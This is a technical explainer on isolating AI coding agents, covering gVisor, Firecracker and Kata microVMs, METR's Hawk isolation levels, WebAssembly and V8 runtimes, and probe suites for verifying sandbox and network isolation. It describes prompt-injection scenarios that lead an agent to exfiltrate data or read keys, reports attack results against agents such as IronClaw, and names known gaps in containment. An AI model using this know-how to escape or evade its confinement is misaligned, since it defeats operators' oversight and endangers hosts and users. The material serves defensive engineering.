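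If a malicious package tries to read Ana's login key, the Sentry finds no such file, because the Gofer never passed on her home directory. An attacker who took over the Sentry could still reach only the folders that the Gofer had opened. The filter doesn't let the Sentry follow symbolic links when it opens files, and Linux prevents it from reaching anything above those folders. To break out, the attacker would also need a flaw in the host's kernel, which shares no code with the Sentry.

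Until 2023, the Gofer carried out every file operation, and the Sentry's filter blocked all such calls. According to gVisor (2023), the change made one common file query more than twice as fast and reduced the running time of realistic workloads by 12%. But it also required a looser filter and let the Sentry override file permissions, so the design now relies more on the host's file isolation. The announcement said the change did not compromise security. According to gVisor's current documentation, *Filesystem*, switching back increases security but reduces speed. Operators who run hostile code and don't need fast file access should probably switch back.

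gVisor doesn't stop Spectre-style attacks, in which a program infers secrets from traces that other programs leave in a shared processor. Its developers say virtual machines are in a similar position, and that the host's kernel or the hardware has to prevent these attacks.

### The same read in a microVM

In a microVM, the test program's `openat` and `read` calls go to a guest kernel, a real Linux kernel that serves only this sandbox. If the guest kernel has read `basket.py` recently, it still has a copy in memory and can return the contents without involving the host. Otherwise, it reads the blocks that hold the file from its virtual disk.

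The processor then leaves the guest (a VM exit), and the hypervisor takes over. With Firecracker, the hypervisor consists of KVM, which is part of the host's kernel and manages the processor's virtualization features, and the virtual machine monitor (VMM), an ordinary program that imitates the disk and other devices. The VMM reads the blocks from a file on the host and passes them to the guest kernel, which completes the `read`. The host's kernel receives the VMM's request for part of a disk file, never a path chosen by the test program.

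The processor also confines the guest to its own memory, so an attacker who takes over the guest kernel still has to find a flaw in KVM or in one of the virtual devices. Fewer devices leave fewer places for such a flaw. QEMU, a VMM that imitates many kinds of hardware, has more than 1.4 million lines of code and can need up to 270 different system calls, more than a typical Ubuntu installation needs. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines, written in the memory-safe language Rust. It provides a disk, a network connection and a serial console, but no USB, graphics or BIOS. It can't start Windows. Each microVM has its own Firecracker process.

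The host's kernel still schedules the microVM and performs its disk reads. Agache and colleagues accept this dependence, citing research that found that only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code. In their experience, a virtual machine monitor mostly uses that code.

A small set of devices can be inconvenient for coding agents. Firecracker's developers removed support for 9p, a protocol that can share a host folder with a guest, so the 2020 version needed another way to bring in a project, such as a disk image. Other microVMs can mount the developer's live folder, which is easier to use but adds host software that the guest can attack.

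### Firecracker's figures, then and now

Conventional virtual machines typically took seconds to start. Agache and colleagues reported that Firecracker started running the customer's code in less than 125 milliseconds and added less than 5 MB of memory per microVM. On a server with 1 TB of memory, which can hold about 8,000 of Lambda's smallest functions, this overhead totals at most 40 GB, or about 4%. AWS had initially aimed for 10%.

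Vendors still quoted the same figures in 2026. Browserbase, which uses Firecracker, explains that the 5 MB covers only the VMM's own bookkeeping, so the guest kernel and its programs need more memory. The start-up time also depends on what the measurement includes. An early article in LWN, a Linux news site, gave about 12 milliseconds for the VMM to start and another 125 for the guest to launch its first program.

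Newer systems reportedly start faster. Northflank, a hosting company, gives a start-time figure for Cloud Hypervisor, a VMM it uses in its own products. Claw Times, a small news site, repeats Tencent's claims about its Cube Sandbox. Alibaba Cloud's *Agent Sandbox* describes a hosted microVM service in public beta.

| System | Time to start | Extra memory per microVM | Rate of creation |
|---|---|---|---|
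| Firecracker, 2020 | Under 125 ms | Under 5 MB | Up to 150 a second on one machine |
| Cloud Hypervisor, 2026 | Under 100 ms | No figure | No figure |
| Tencent's Cube Sandbox, 2026 | Under 60 ms, or 67 ms on average with 50 starting at once | Under 5 MB | No figure |
| Alibaba Cloud, 2026 | No figure | No figure | Up to 15,000 a minute across the service |

All of these figures come from developers or vendors, and the figures measure different things. Tencent achieves its time by preparing resources in advance and copying existing machines, so the figure doesn't measure how fast a new kernel boots. Still, a tenth of a second is short compared with a typical model response, so the older objection that virtual machines start too slowly has little force against microVMs on Linux servers.

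### Kata Containers, warm pools and snapshots

Firecracker replaces QEMU, but it doesn't unpack container images or assign them to machines. Many organisations use Kubernetes for that, which runs containers across a group of machines, or nodes, in units called pods. Kata Containers connects Kubernetes to microVMs by running each pod in a lightweight virtual machine with its own guest kernel. The operator selects Kata or gVisor with one field, the runtime class, in the pod's definition. In 2020 Kata used QEMU, but it also works with smaller VMMs such as Cloud Hypervisor, which Northflank uses.

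Even if a sandbox boots quickly, a user may have to wait while it downloads an image or starts services. An operator can avoid this wait by keeping a warm pool, which means starting sandboxes in advance, giving one to each new job and starting replacements in the background. But idle sandboxes take up memory. For example, 20 sandboxes that use 2 GB each occupy 40 GB.

A snapshot can save even more time. It records a running virtual machine's memory, processor state and disk, so the restored machine continues from that moment without booting. Suppose each of 500 test runs needs a database that takes 90 seconds to start and fill. Repeating that setup for every run would take 12.5 hours of machine time, while a snapshot lets the operator set up the database once and copy the running machine for each test. A container image can't do this because it stores files but no running programs.

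*What Is a Firecracker microVM?*, an article from the hosting company Fly.io, recommends taking a snapshot before running unknown code and restoring it afterwards. It says the saved state is small and quick to restore because Firecracker has few devices. A snapshot can preserve secrets, so operators should take it before loading any secrets. Each microVM restored from the snapshot also starts with the same random-number generator state, so it needs fresh randomness.

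These techniques matter most in reinforcement learning, where a model practises on a huge number of tasks. *NitroBox*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, cites studies showing that creating, running and resetting containers takes up a significant part of these practice runs. It attributes this partly to features that keep customers separate, which training doesn't need. Omitting them is reasonable when one company owns everything on the machine, but a hijacked agent could still damage the company's other training jobs.

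### How METR's Hawk chooses a kernel

METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, uses both gVisor and microVMs in Hawk, its software for running Inspect evaluations on Kubernetes. As of late 2026, METR's documentation, *Isolation Levels*, defines two levels. At `standard`, the default unless an operator changes it, the agent's commands usually run in an ordinary container on the node's kernel. Each attempt still gets a fresh container with a system-call filter, and starts without internet access unless the task requests it.

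The `strict` level makes three changes:

- A program can't gain powers it didn't start with. The agent may still be root, but root keeps only six of its usual capabilities, such as changing a file's owner.
- The person who starts the evaluation determines what the sandbox can reach, and the task can't add to the list.
- The sandbox runs in a hardened runtime, METR's term for one that separates it from the node's kernel.

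| Runtime | Where the agent's system calls go | When Hawk uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The node's kernel | By default at `standard` |
| gVisor | A user-space kernel on the node | At `strict`, unless the operator has chosen Nitro |
| Nitro Sandbox | Its own kernel, in a microVM on Amazon's Nitro hypervisor | At `strict`, if the operator has chosen it |
| Kata | Its own kernel, in a specially hardened microVM | When the user or the task requests it by name |

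Some sandboxes can't run on Nitro, for example because they need a shared storage volume or are too large. If Hawk chose Nitro automatically, it moves these sandboxes to gVisor and logs the reason. If the user explicitly asked for Nitro, Hawk doesn't switch to gVisor and usually refuses the run. It also refuses a `strict` run when it can't provide one of that level's controls.

Two evaluations labelled `strict` can therefore run on quite different kernels. METR evidently considers both acceptable, but the audit record should include the runtime as well as the level.

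Inspecting a sandbox from the inside is an unreliable way to judge its isolation. In gVisor, some dangerous controls appear accessible, including a file that can crash or restart an ordinary Linux machine. gVisor only imitates these controls, so writing to that file never affects the host. METR therefore advises judging escape tests by whether the agent reached the host.

An agent can also easily recognise gVisor, which includes its name in the kernel version and fills the kernel log with jokes such as "Digging up root...". This could make a test environment look artificial, although companies also use gVisor for ordinary work.

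### What stops working

None of Hawk's hardened runtimes gives a sandbox access to a graphics processor (GPU). At `strict`, Hawk refuses a task that requests one unless the user sets `allow_gpu`. If the user does, the container with the GPU runs on the node's kernel, while the task's other containers keep their hardened runtime. METR recommends compensating by cutting off internet access, monitoring more closely or requiring human approval. Agents need GPUs to train models, so tests of AI research ability lose the kernel boundary. gVisor itself can work with GPUs. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), three Tencent engineers, explain in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* that they chose gVisor partly because it works better with GPUs.

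Programs built for 32-bit processors don't run on Kata in Hawk, and they run on Nitro only if the operator or user enables them. A version of Nitro supports them, but supporting them leaves a gap in its system-call filter.

Nested sandboxes, such as bubblewrap and Chromium's built-in sandbox, fail on Nitro because its guest kernel has no user namespaces. An agent such as Codex, which uses bubblewrap on Linux, would therefore have trouble starting its own sandbox there. METR advises running such tasks on gVisor, which provides its own user namespaces.

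MicroVMs also have stricter resource limits. On Nitro, a sandbox can't exceed its assigned processor time or memory even briefly, and its disk is 10 GiB unless the task sets another size. Hawk stops a Kata microVM that moves more than about 8 GiB of data in or out over its lifetime, so METR suggests putting large datasets in the image.

Kata's locked-down mode delays every program start until Hawk has recorded it. With half a processor, a loop that started programs one after another ran about 35 a second, compared with about 410 in the open mode, which doesn't wait. A build that starts 5,000 programs in sequence would spend about 143 seconds starting them instead of 12. The slowdown is much smaller for parallel work. Eight loops together started 190 programs a second instead of 360, and 64 loops were as fast as in the open mode. Both modes use the same virtual machine, so the delay comes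 from the recording and doesn't measure the overhead of a separate kernel. The delay may be worth accepting for a dangerous evaluation, where investigators will want a complete list of the programs the agent ran.

gVisor's compatibility depends on how accurately the Sentry imitates Linux. Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents, and Tan and colleagues compared gVisor with ordinary containers on 74,379 coding tasks from ten datasets. Ordinary containers gave the correct result in 86.78% of cases and gVisor in 85.18%, or 86.91% after the engineers had fixed the faults they found. Many failures came from a few software projects, so a single fix could repair hundreds of cases. One fault caused the terminal program tmux to use almost an entire processor core in every sandbox.

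Some tasks still fail in gVisor despite these totals. After the fixes, gVisor was ahead on four datasets, behind on three and level on three. A sandbox is unlikely to help code pass more tests, so gVisor's leads probably reflect unstable tests, and they offset some real failures in the total. In Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, every task passed in ordinary containers but two still failed in gVisor.

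The comparison also shows why a team should test its tasks in an ordinary container first. About 13% of the tasks failed there too, and without that baseline the engineers could have blamed gVisor for those failures. gVisor's imitation of Linux is also improving. In 2026 it gained support for systemd, which manages background services on many Linux systems.

Tan and colleagues also chose gVisor for its cost. It runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines, whereas they say microVMs need bare-metal hosts, which are physical servers without a cloud provider's virtualization layer. This cost advantage matters less to a company that already owns its servers.

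### Agent Sandbox for Kubernetes

Organisations that already use Kubernetes can get much of this from Agent Sandbox, an open-source project unrelated to Alibaba Cloud's service of the same name. It adds a "Sandbox" type to Kubernetes for a single long-lived workload with a stable identity (Narasimha, 2026, *Containing the Autonomous Operator*). A template defines the image and settings, and a program can claim a ready sandbox from a warm pool. In one of the project's examples, a trusted training process sends the model's code to a gVisor sandbox instead of running it locally.

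Agent Sandbox's *Filesystem* describes a Python interface for reading, writing and listing files, much like the adapters of Inspect or Strands. The page's minimal template doesn't specify gVisor or Kata, so on a cluster with ordinary defaults the example runs in a container on the node's kernel, even though the resource is called a sandbox. A developer can check this by reading the pod's runtime class with a command from the project's gVisor guide.

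Besides a separate kernel, Narasimha recommends a separate sandbox for each session. His example also withholds Kubernetes credentials, runs programs as an ordinary user, makes the main file system read-only, and limits memory, processor time and disk space. These controls are sensible, but he reports no measurements of attacks or overhead, so their effect remains untested.

According to Agent Sandbox, Kubernetes' direct port-forwarding doesn't work with gVisor or Kata, so developers who want to view a website the agent has built have to connect through a separate router that the operator installs.

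### SideKernel and the Mac

A developer on a Mac usually works alone and wants the agent to use her files, tools and logins. Prasakis built SideKernel to make microVMs convenient for such developers. It uses Apple's virtualization software to start a small Linux kernel from the Kata project with an Ubuntu file system. Each time the developer types `sidekernel` in a project folder, a new microVM opens with that folder mounted. A `save` command keeps installed packages and settings for later sessions.

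Prasakis based the design on his survey. Of its 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents. Among these users, 26 currently used a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one. Of those who had never used one, 21 had never considered it, 11 didn't know of a good option and 9 thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort.

Seven of the 35 said the sandbox built into their coding agent was sufficient. If all seven were running it, about 49% of the agent users had some isolation, rather than the reported 38%. But Prasakis expects lower use among developers in general, because a third of the agent users in his sample worked in security. The respondents also chose mostly from prepared answers, which may have influenced what they reported.

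The 33 current and former users complained most about setting everything up again and getting network ports to work, with eight mentions each. Seven found file sharing difficult, and only four mentioned slowness. This suggests convenience matters more than speed, though the survey would have missed anyone who rejected virtual machines as too slow without trying one.

SideKernel addresses these complaints. It copies the agent's skills and plugins from the Mac, shares Claude Code's login without keeping the credentials in the guest, and automatically makes the sandbox's network ports available on the Mac. With the ports available, a hostile agent can offer a malicious service that appears to run on the developer's own machine, a risk Prasakis accepts.

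In Prasakis's comparison of five sandboxes, SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19 of 23 tests, while the other three passed 12. He designed the tests around the survey's complaints and ran them himself. They measured whether a feature existed rather than how easy it was to use. Prasakis has tried SideKernel only on M1 and M4 chips with one version of macOS, and nobody has formally reviewed its security.

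## The case for language runtimes that grant no access by default

A program that adds up a column of figures needs only the figures and somewhere to put the total, not a shell, a package manager or a network connection. Containers and microVMs usually supply a whole Linux system, which the harness then has to restrict. Advocates of language runtimes prefer to give the agent's code no access by default. The code runs inside a runtime, a program that executes code in a particular language or format, and it can reach only the functions that the harness passes in.

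Varda, Pai and Gupta, in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, give an example from Cloudflare, a company that runs customers' code in its data centres. A user asks for a summary of Alice's recent chat messages. The agent writes a two-line script that calls a single function, `getHistory(1000)`, and keeps only the messages from Alice, so the model has to read only those instead of all 1,000.

There is also a security argument. Soul Brews Studio's *WASM Plugin Runtime* explains why an agent project added WebAssembly plugins alongside its TypeScript ones. A TypeScript plugin ran with all the developer's permissions, so it could read the developer's login key as easily as it could call the project's own functions.

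### Memory, calls and imports in WebAssembly

Developers can compile programs written in Rust, C, Go or several other languages into WebAssembly modules. A module typically has one block of memory, called linear memory. Its addresses are positions in that block, counted from zero, so none of them refers to the harness's own memory. If the module tries to read or write past the end of the block, such as at address 20,000,000 in a 10 MB block, the runtime stops it with an error called a trap.

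Checking every access in software would be slow, so many runtimes let the processor do it. ClojureWasm, a small runtime, reserves a guard region of slightly more than 4 GiB that no program may touch. An out-of-range access falls in this region, so the processor reports a fault, which the runtime turns into a trap. Wasmtime, a widely used open-source runtime, also puts a 2 GB guard region in front of the memory block. A module cannot reach that region, so it matters only if Wasmtime itself has a bug.

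The runtime also restricts function calls. Each function declares the types of its arguments and results, and the runtime checks the module against these declarations before running it. A call can enter a function only at its beginning. Attackers often take over ordinary programs by overwriting return addresses, which tell the processor where to continue after a call. The runtime keeps these addresses out of the module's reach.

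WebAssembly has no instruction for making a system call. A module lists the outside functions it needs, called imports, and the host (here the harness) supplies them. Without imports, a module can compute but can't open a file, contact a server or read the time.

These rules protect the host better than they protect the module. According to WebAssembly, the bounds check covers the whole block, so a bug in a C library can still overwrite neighbouring data inside it. A malicious file could corrupt the program that reads it, and the corrupted program could then misuse any function the host supplied.

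Many existing programs open files, read a clock and get random numbers. WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, is a standard set of functions for these tasks, so developers don't have to invent new ones for every host. The host still chooses what access to grant. In the extension system that scopecreep-zip documents, an extension can always use clocks and random numbers. It needs a grant to read or write files, and can do so only in directories it has declared. It cannot be granted network access.

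### V8 isolates and restricted interpreters

JavaScript reaches a similar result by other means. A script can't calculate memory addresses, and the language has no built-in way to open a file or a network connection, so browsers and servers add functions that do this. V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, can run many separate instances, called isolates, in one process.

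Cloudflare has run customers' code in isolates for eight years. In March 2026 it opened a beta of Dynamic Workers, which let a developer's program start a new isolate for code that an agent has just written. The developer passes in an object for each service the code may use, such as a chat room, and can block internet access with one setting.

Varda and colleagues report that an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes, so it starts about 100 times faster than a typical container and uses 10 to 100 times less memory. A harness can therefore create an isolate for one snippet and throw it away afterwards. But the speed advantage over microVMs is much smaller, and Sandlock starts about as fast as an isolate. Lower memory use is probably the stronger argument for a service with very many users. 10,000 sandboxes would occupy 30 GB at 3 MB each and 3 TB at 300 MB each.

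A restricted interpreter is a small language engine inside another program, with most of the usual functions missing. lanekeep uses the QuickJS engine this way to run rules written in JavaScript. lanekeep's documentation says that the functions for files, processes, the network and the clock "are not restricted, they are absent". The developers enable only the optional engine features they want, so a feature they overlook stays off.

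### A script with one function

Suppose Ana wants an agent to summarize `orders.csv`, a list of sales from her web shop. The agent writes a short program, and the harness compiles it to WebAssembly and supplies one function:

`read-orders: func() -> string`

The function takes no arguments and returns text. When the program calls it, the runtime hands control to the harness, which opens `orders.csv` with ordinary system calls under Ana's account. The harness copies the text into the program's linear memory, and the program counts the orders, adds up the prices and returns "412 orders, £18,540 in total". The program never receives a file path or a file descriptor, so it can't request a different file.

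Suppose a customer hides instructions in the comment field of an order, and these instructions lead the agent to write a program that sends the list to an outside server. That program needs a function for opening a connection, so its import list contains a second entry. The harness has not supplied that function, so the runtime does not start the program. In a JavaScript isolate without a connection function, the script would start but stop with an error at the line that uses the unknown name. In both cases, unlike in the bubblewrap sandbox, the host's kernel never receives a request to connect.

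Leaving a function out of a runtime has an advantage over including it and refusing calls to it, because the refusal depends on code that may contain a mistake, as it did in Anthropic's sandbox-runtime. The plugin runtime forge_host is about as strict as possible, since it supplies one function for logging and one for converting upper and lower case, and leaves out WASI. Agent systems that need web access usually settle for refusing calls. In Dynamic Workers, for example, JavaScript's `fetch` function still exists when the developer blocks internet access.

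### IronClaw's six functions

IronClaw, one of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, runs untrusted tools in WebAssembly. According to NEAR AI's *IronClaw*, the project's documentation, a user can also describe a tool that doesn't exist yet, and the agent builds it as a WebAssembly module. The interface file of IronClaw 0.4.0 lists everything such a tool can request from the host:

| Function | What the tool can do | Restrictions |
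|---|---|---|
| `log` | Record a message | 1,000 messages per run, 4 KB each |
| `now-millis` | Read the time in milliseconds | None listed |
| `workspace-read` | Read a file in the workspace | Needs permission, and the path can't lead outside the workspace |
| `http-request` | Contact a web service | Needs permission, and works only for approved hosts and paths |
| `tool-invoke` | Run another tool | Needs permission, and works only for tools to which the host has given an alias |
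| `secret-exists` | Check whether a named secret exists | Needs permission, and never returns the secret |

The list contains no function for writing files or running commands. It includes `http-request` even for tools that aren't allowed to use it, but the function returns an error if they call it. When a permitted request needs a password or key, the host adds it outside the sandbox.

IronClaw 0.22.0 also limits each tool to 10 MB of memory by default. It gives the tool a budget of "fuel" that the runtime uses up as it executes instructions. A separate timer stops endless loops. Each run gets a fresh instance of the module, and IronClaw discards any instance that has trapped.

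Pirch and colleagues tested IronClaw with its recommended settings. Of their 16 attacks, seven succeeded, five failed and four didn't apply, partly because IronClaw has fewer features than its rivals. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw. Four of the five attacks aimed at sandboxing failed against IronClaw, including attempts to collect credentials and overwrite the agent's own code. The fifth succeeded in changing the agent's configuration, which the researchers attribute to a minor mistake.

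An attempt to fetch an arbitrary web page also succeeded, although IronClaw restricts the addresses its sandboxed tools can contact. The sandbox covers only tools that the agent calls directly, not those on servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Pirch and colleagues conclude that a sandbox is effective only if every relevant action passes through it. These results show that a strong runtime gives little protection when an agent has other ways to act, but they don't reveal a weakness in WebAssembly itself.

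The test and both interface descriptions cover older versions. NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v1.0.0-rc.1* (2026) announced a ground-up rebuild on 20 July, with a new extension system, so the results may not apply to the current program.

In other agents, WebAssembly is optional. The default build of ZeroClaw omits its WebAssembly sandbox to keep the program at 4.6 MB. An OpenClaw plugin gives agents a tool that runs WebAssembly modules with no access by default, but agents can choose whether to use it, so the plugin doesn't confine an agent that also has an ordinary shell.

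### Shells, compilers and native packages

Much of a coding agent's work needs more than a few functions. To fix Ana's shop, the agent has to run Git, a package manager and the existing tests, and each of these starts other programs and relies on a normal file system. Many Python packages also contain native code, compiled for a particular processor and operating system, which a WebAssembly runtime can't run unless someone recompiles it. The clawk project, which runs agents in virtual machines, gives Docker and Kubernetes as the clearest examples of software that needs "a real machine, not a sandboxed process".

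Cloudflare replies that the programming language matters less for a model than for a person. Dynamic Workers can run Python and WebAssembly, but small snippets load and run much faster in JavaScript, and models write JavaScript well. This argument is persuasive for snippets the agent writes from scratch, but it doesn't help when the user asks the agent to repair an existing program in another language.

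Cloudflare also offers a library that imitates a file system. The agent's code can search files, replace text and plan several edits at once. If one write in a batch fails, the library undoes the earlier ones. This covers many editing tasks, but an agent can't use it to start a native compiler. Cloudflare sells containers for such work.

Several agents combine the approaches. IronClaw had a separate Docker sandbox for running commands. Codex confines shell commands with the operating system's restrictions, and according to Barbaste and colleagues, it can also run tool calls as code in V8. A harness could sensibly use an isolate for short scripts that call services, and a container or a microVM for builds and tests.

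### Flaws in the runtime and its compiler

*Security and Correctness in Wasmtime* (2022) acknowledges that WebAssembly's guarantees hold only if the runtime implements them correctly. Most runtimes compile modules to machine code for speed, and a compiler that omits or miscalculates a bounds check can let a module access memory outside its sandbox.

Mondoo's *CVE-2026-34987* describes such a flaw in Winch, an optional Wasmtime compiler, that could let a module reach host memory outside its own block. Guard regions didn't prevent this. Wasmtime's default compiler, Cranelift, didn't have the flaw. ETECS's *CVE-2026-34988* describes a second flaw, in which Wasmtime, in certain configurations, reused memory without resetting its permissions, so an instance could read data left by the previous one. Starting a fresh instance for every run, as IronClaw did, doesn't help if the new instance gets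 memory that wasn't properly reset. Wasmtime's developers have fixed both flaws.

Some compiler errors do less damage. JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-1357* reports that on some older processors, Cranelift loaded 16 bytes where it should have loaded 8. With guard regions turned off, the extra bytes went where the module couldn't see them, so an attacker would have needed a second bug to read them.

The developers put considerable work into preventing such errors. *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (Bytecode Alliance, 2026) lists measures including the use of Rust, continuous testing with generated inputs, and a formally verified code generator.

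The compiler also has to process any module an attacker submits. Bytecode Alliance's *Lucet security overview*, written for an older runtime, calls a changing compiler "a rich attack surface" and recommends extra protection. One project compiled each module in a minimal, single-use container.

V8 is harder to secure than a hypervisor, as Varda and colleagues admit. It has a more complicated attack surface, and security bugs in it are more common. Cloudflare therefore supplements isolates with other defenses. It installs V8 security patches within hours, adds a second sandbox around the first, separates customers by assessed risk and uses a processor feature that protects regions of memory. Few companies could do all this, so a developer who embeds V8 in a harness shouldn't assume the same protection.

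adk-sandbox's *Crate adk_sandbox* executes WebAssembly modules inside the host's own process. This avoids the overhead of starting another program, but a module that escapes the runtime would share memory with everything the process holds, which may include keys and approval rules. If the runtime ran in a separate process, an escaped module would still have to get past the operating system's restrictions.

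### Timing side channels

Spectre-style attacks can also work against a runtime without breaking any of its rules. Processors predict the outcome of a bounds check and keep executing code before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, they discard the work, but an attacker may still detect its traces by timing other operations. The risk is greater when several customers' code shares a process, because the protections between processes don't apply.

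Wasmtime's developers describe one defence in Bytecode Alliance's *Stream* (2024), an archive of their discussions. A wrong guess leads to an empty address instead of a secret one if the compiled code contains an explicit bounds check, and even a wrongly guessed address lands in the guard if Wasmtime relies on guard regions. In another *Stream* discussion, a developer adds that an attacker has to repeat such a measurement many times, while later instances may run in different memory or even a different process.

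Withholding a precise clock makes the measurements harder, and forge_host and lanekeep provide no clock. None of these defenses rules out a leak. Operators who run code from competing companies should at least give each company its own process, as Chrome does for websites.

Running the runtime inside a microVM gives stronger protection. Starting a microVM for every snippet would lose most of the speed and memory advantage, but a service can start one for each customer and run all of that customer's snippets as isolates inside it. A flaw in V8 then exposes only that customer's data, and an attacker needs a second flaw to reach other customers' data.

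### Functions that give the access back

If Ana's harness replaced `read-orders` with `read-file(path)`, the program could request her login key, and only the harness's check of the path could stop it. A function called `run-command` would restore almost all the access the runtime had removed. The lanekeep developers treat every new host function as widening the trust boundary and record it as a new version of the interface.

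Functions can also be risky in combination. IronClaw's `tool-invoke` lets one tool call another, and so indirectly do whatever that tool can do. In Cloudflare's chat example, the interface includes a function for posting messages, so a script that also received `read-orders` could publish Ana's sales to the whole chat room. A developer therefore has to consider all the functions together and where data can go from each.

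Varda and colleagues recommend writing a narrow function for each permitted action instead of filtering web requests. A filter has to handle every address, header and parameter that could change what a request does, whereas a function that only reads chat history can't delete the chat. Writing narrow functions takes more work for each new service, and developers under time pressure may pass in a general-purpose function instead. A separate process or a microVM won't restrict what that function can do, because the harness runs it outside the sandbox with the harness's own permissions.

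## What a simulated sandbox leaves untested

Suppose Ana runs her agent 500 times in a fixture sandbox before she lets it work on her web shop. In 20 of those runs, a planted instruction leads the agent to try to read her login key. The fixture returns "Permission denied", and the agent gives up. Ana has learned that her agent follows the instruction in 4% of runs and that her harness passes the error on correctly. She still doesn't know whether a real sandbox would protect the key, because a programmer wrote the refusal before the test began.

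Advocates of simulation can reply that Ana chose a crude fixture. An in-memory shell interprets shell commands itself and keeps the files in its own memory, so it works out each answer from rules. If a script can't escape such a shell, that is a real result about the shell. The disagreement is over whether the result still applies once the developer switches to a container or a virtual machine for real work.

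### Five probes in two environments

Bashkit and just-bash are in-memory shells. Bashkit has its own versions of 164 commands, written in Rust, and never starts a real process. just-bash is written in TypeScript.

Five harmless probes show how such a shell differs from a real provider, in this case a Linux container. The policy allows one writable folder, 50 processes, 512 MB of memory and one web server. The files and secrets are dummies, and the team owns every server involved. The table's entries are predictions based on the shells' documentation and how Linux works, not measurements.

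| Probe | In-memory shell | Linux container |
|---|---|---|
| Write through a link that points outside the workspace | Bashkit stores links but never follows them, so the write can't reach the target | The kernel follows the link, then applies the target's permissions and mount rules |
| Exceed the process or memory limit | No second process exists, and Bashkit stops the script after a set number of commands or loop iterations | A control group refuses the 51st process, or the kernel kills a process that uses too much memory |
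| Contact a server that isn't on the allowlist | Bashkit compares the address with its list and sends nothing | The program tries to connect, and a firewall or proxy has to stop it |
| Read an environment variable that should be absent | The script sees only the variables the harness gave the shell | The result depends on which variables the provider passes to the command |
| Leave a background process after a timeout | Bashkit runs background jobs in the foreground, so none is left over | A child process can survive if the provider kills only its parent |

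Both environments may pass all five probes, but for different reasons. Suppose the container's provider has a fault: when a command times out, it kills the shell but not the programs the shell started. The probe sets a 5-second limit and starts a background process that writes a marker file after 20 seconds. In the container, the marker appears 15 seconds after the harness records the command as finished, perhaps while a scorer is reading the same folder. This can't happen in Bashkit, because it has no second process to leave behind. Even 10,000 runs in Bashkit wouldn't reveal the fault, because Bashkit replaces the code that contains it.

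The link probe needs one version that writes through a link with a shell command, as the agent can, and another that uses the adapter's `write_file` method, as the harness may, often from a more powerful account. UK AISI requires Inspect's file methods to apply a named user's permissions even when they follow links or create missing folders. A provider might enforce those permissions correctly for the agent's commands but not in its own file methods, so a tester who tries only the shell could miss the fault.

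If Ana also uses Bashkit in production, its test results apply there. Bashkit then confines scripts much as a restricted interpreter does, by leaving functions out. But its documented limits cover things like commands, loops and output, not the memory and processor time that a control group measures. The README in Incanta's copy of *just-bash* warns that the shell isn't fully robust against input designed to exhaust its resources, and recommends operating-system isolation against such input. *just-bash* also can't run compiled programs.

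Switching sandbox providers can take a one-word configuration change. Tuist's *The network is the open side of the sandbox* describes Condukt, a toolkit with three sandbox backends. `Sandbox.Virtual` uses an in-memory file system, `Sandbox.Local` works on the host, and `Sandbox.Kubernetes` gives each session its own pod. Tuist's developers consider `Sandbox.Kubernetes` the only backend where they can do something useful about the network. If a developer tests with `Virtual` and deploys with `Local`, most of the probe results become irrelevant.

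A fixture is still the better tool for testing how the harness handles a sandbox's responses. It can raise the "no_response" timeout on demand, whereas a tester using Docker would have to make it stall at the right moment. The tester can then check that the harness treats the timeout as an infrastructure error, without counting it as a wrong answer, repeating a command with side effects or showing Docker's own error message to the model. These tests take seconds and can run after every change to the harness's code, but isolation tests have to run on the real provider.

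### A test suite with positive controls

A provider should pass all five probes before anyone uses it in production. Each probe needs a positive control, which is a similar action that the policy permits and that must succeed. For networks, Aident AI's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation*, a vendor's guide, requires forbidden routes to fail while approved ones work. A failed request alone doesn't show that the sandbox blocked it, because the download program may be missing, name lookup may be broken or the test server may be down.

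| Probe | Must fail | Positive control, which must succeed | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Writing to a dummy file outside the workspace through a link | Writing to a file inside the workspace through a link | The contents of both files, read by the tester |
| Limits | Running 60 short processes at once | Running 40 | The process count and the provider's report |
| Network | Fetching a page from a test server that isn't on the allowlist | Fetching a page from the allowed server | The replies and both servers' logs |
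| Environment | Reading a dummy secret set in the harness | Reading a harmless variable passed in on purpose | The command's output |
| Background process | Writing a marker after the command has timed out | Writing the same marker with a longer time limit | The workspace, after the marker is due |

For the network probe, the sandbox passes only if the forbidden request fails and the allowed one succeeds. If both fail, the result is inconclusive because the network may be broken. If the sandbox has no permitted destinations, the tester has to run the control elsewhere, for example by sending the same request from a second sandbox with network access to confirm that the program works and the server is up.

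Trying to open a connection is a poor test of whether a sandbox's network is closed. E2B, which hosts sandboxes for agents, says its firewall has to accept a connection before it can check whether the destination is allowed. A program in the sandbox may therefore see an open connection even though no data reaches the server. E2B recommends checking for a real reply, such as a web status code. The tester can put a random string on the test server's page and look for it in the reply. The tester can also check the server's log, because a request can carry a secret out even if no reply comes back.

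METR's evaluation software, Hawk, has a similar quirk. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, one of Hawk's network set-ups accepts each connection before its proxy has reached the destination, so a port scan shows every port as open. That set-up allows access to the whole internet, but the scan still wouldn't show which ports are actually open on the server.

Testing that the sandbox blocks one unlisted address isn't enough. When an E2B allowlist contains a domain name, E2B by default also permits all traffic to Google's public DNS server at 8.8.8.8. A test that tried some other unlisted address would find it blocked and miss this exception. The tests should include any address that the provider opens for its own purposes.

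The suite has to run against the exact configuration the team will use, because the same provider may be isolated in one set-up but not in another. It should run again whenever someone changes the provider, the image or the network settings. For instance, Hawk's network guarantees apply only to its Kubernetes provider, and METR tells users of other providers to verify their isolation separately.

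Hawk doesn't yet run such a suite itself. METR relies on refusing unsafe configurations and asks users to read the final network settings before a sensitive run. Reading the settings catches a wrong entry in the allowlist, but not a firewall that fails to apply a correct one. A short probe at the start of each sandbox would catch that failure and add a few seconds.

Passing the suite means the provider applies its ordinary rules in ordinary cases. The probes don't search for unknown kernel or hypervisor flaws, which an attacker would look for.

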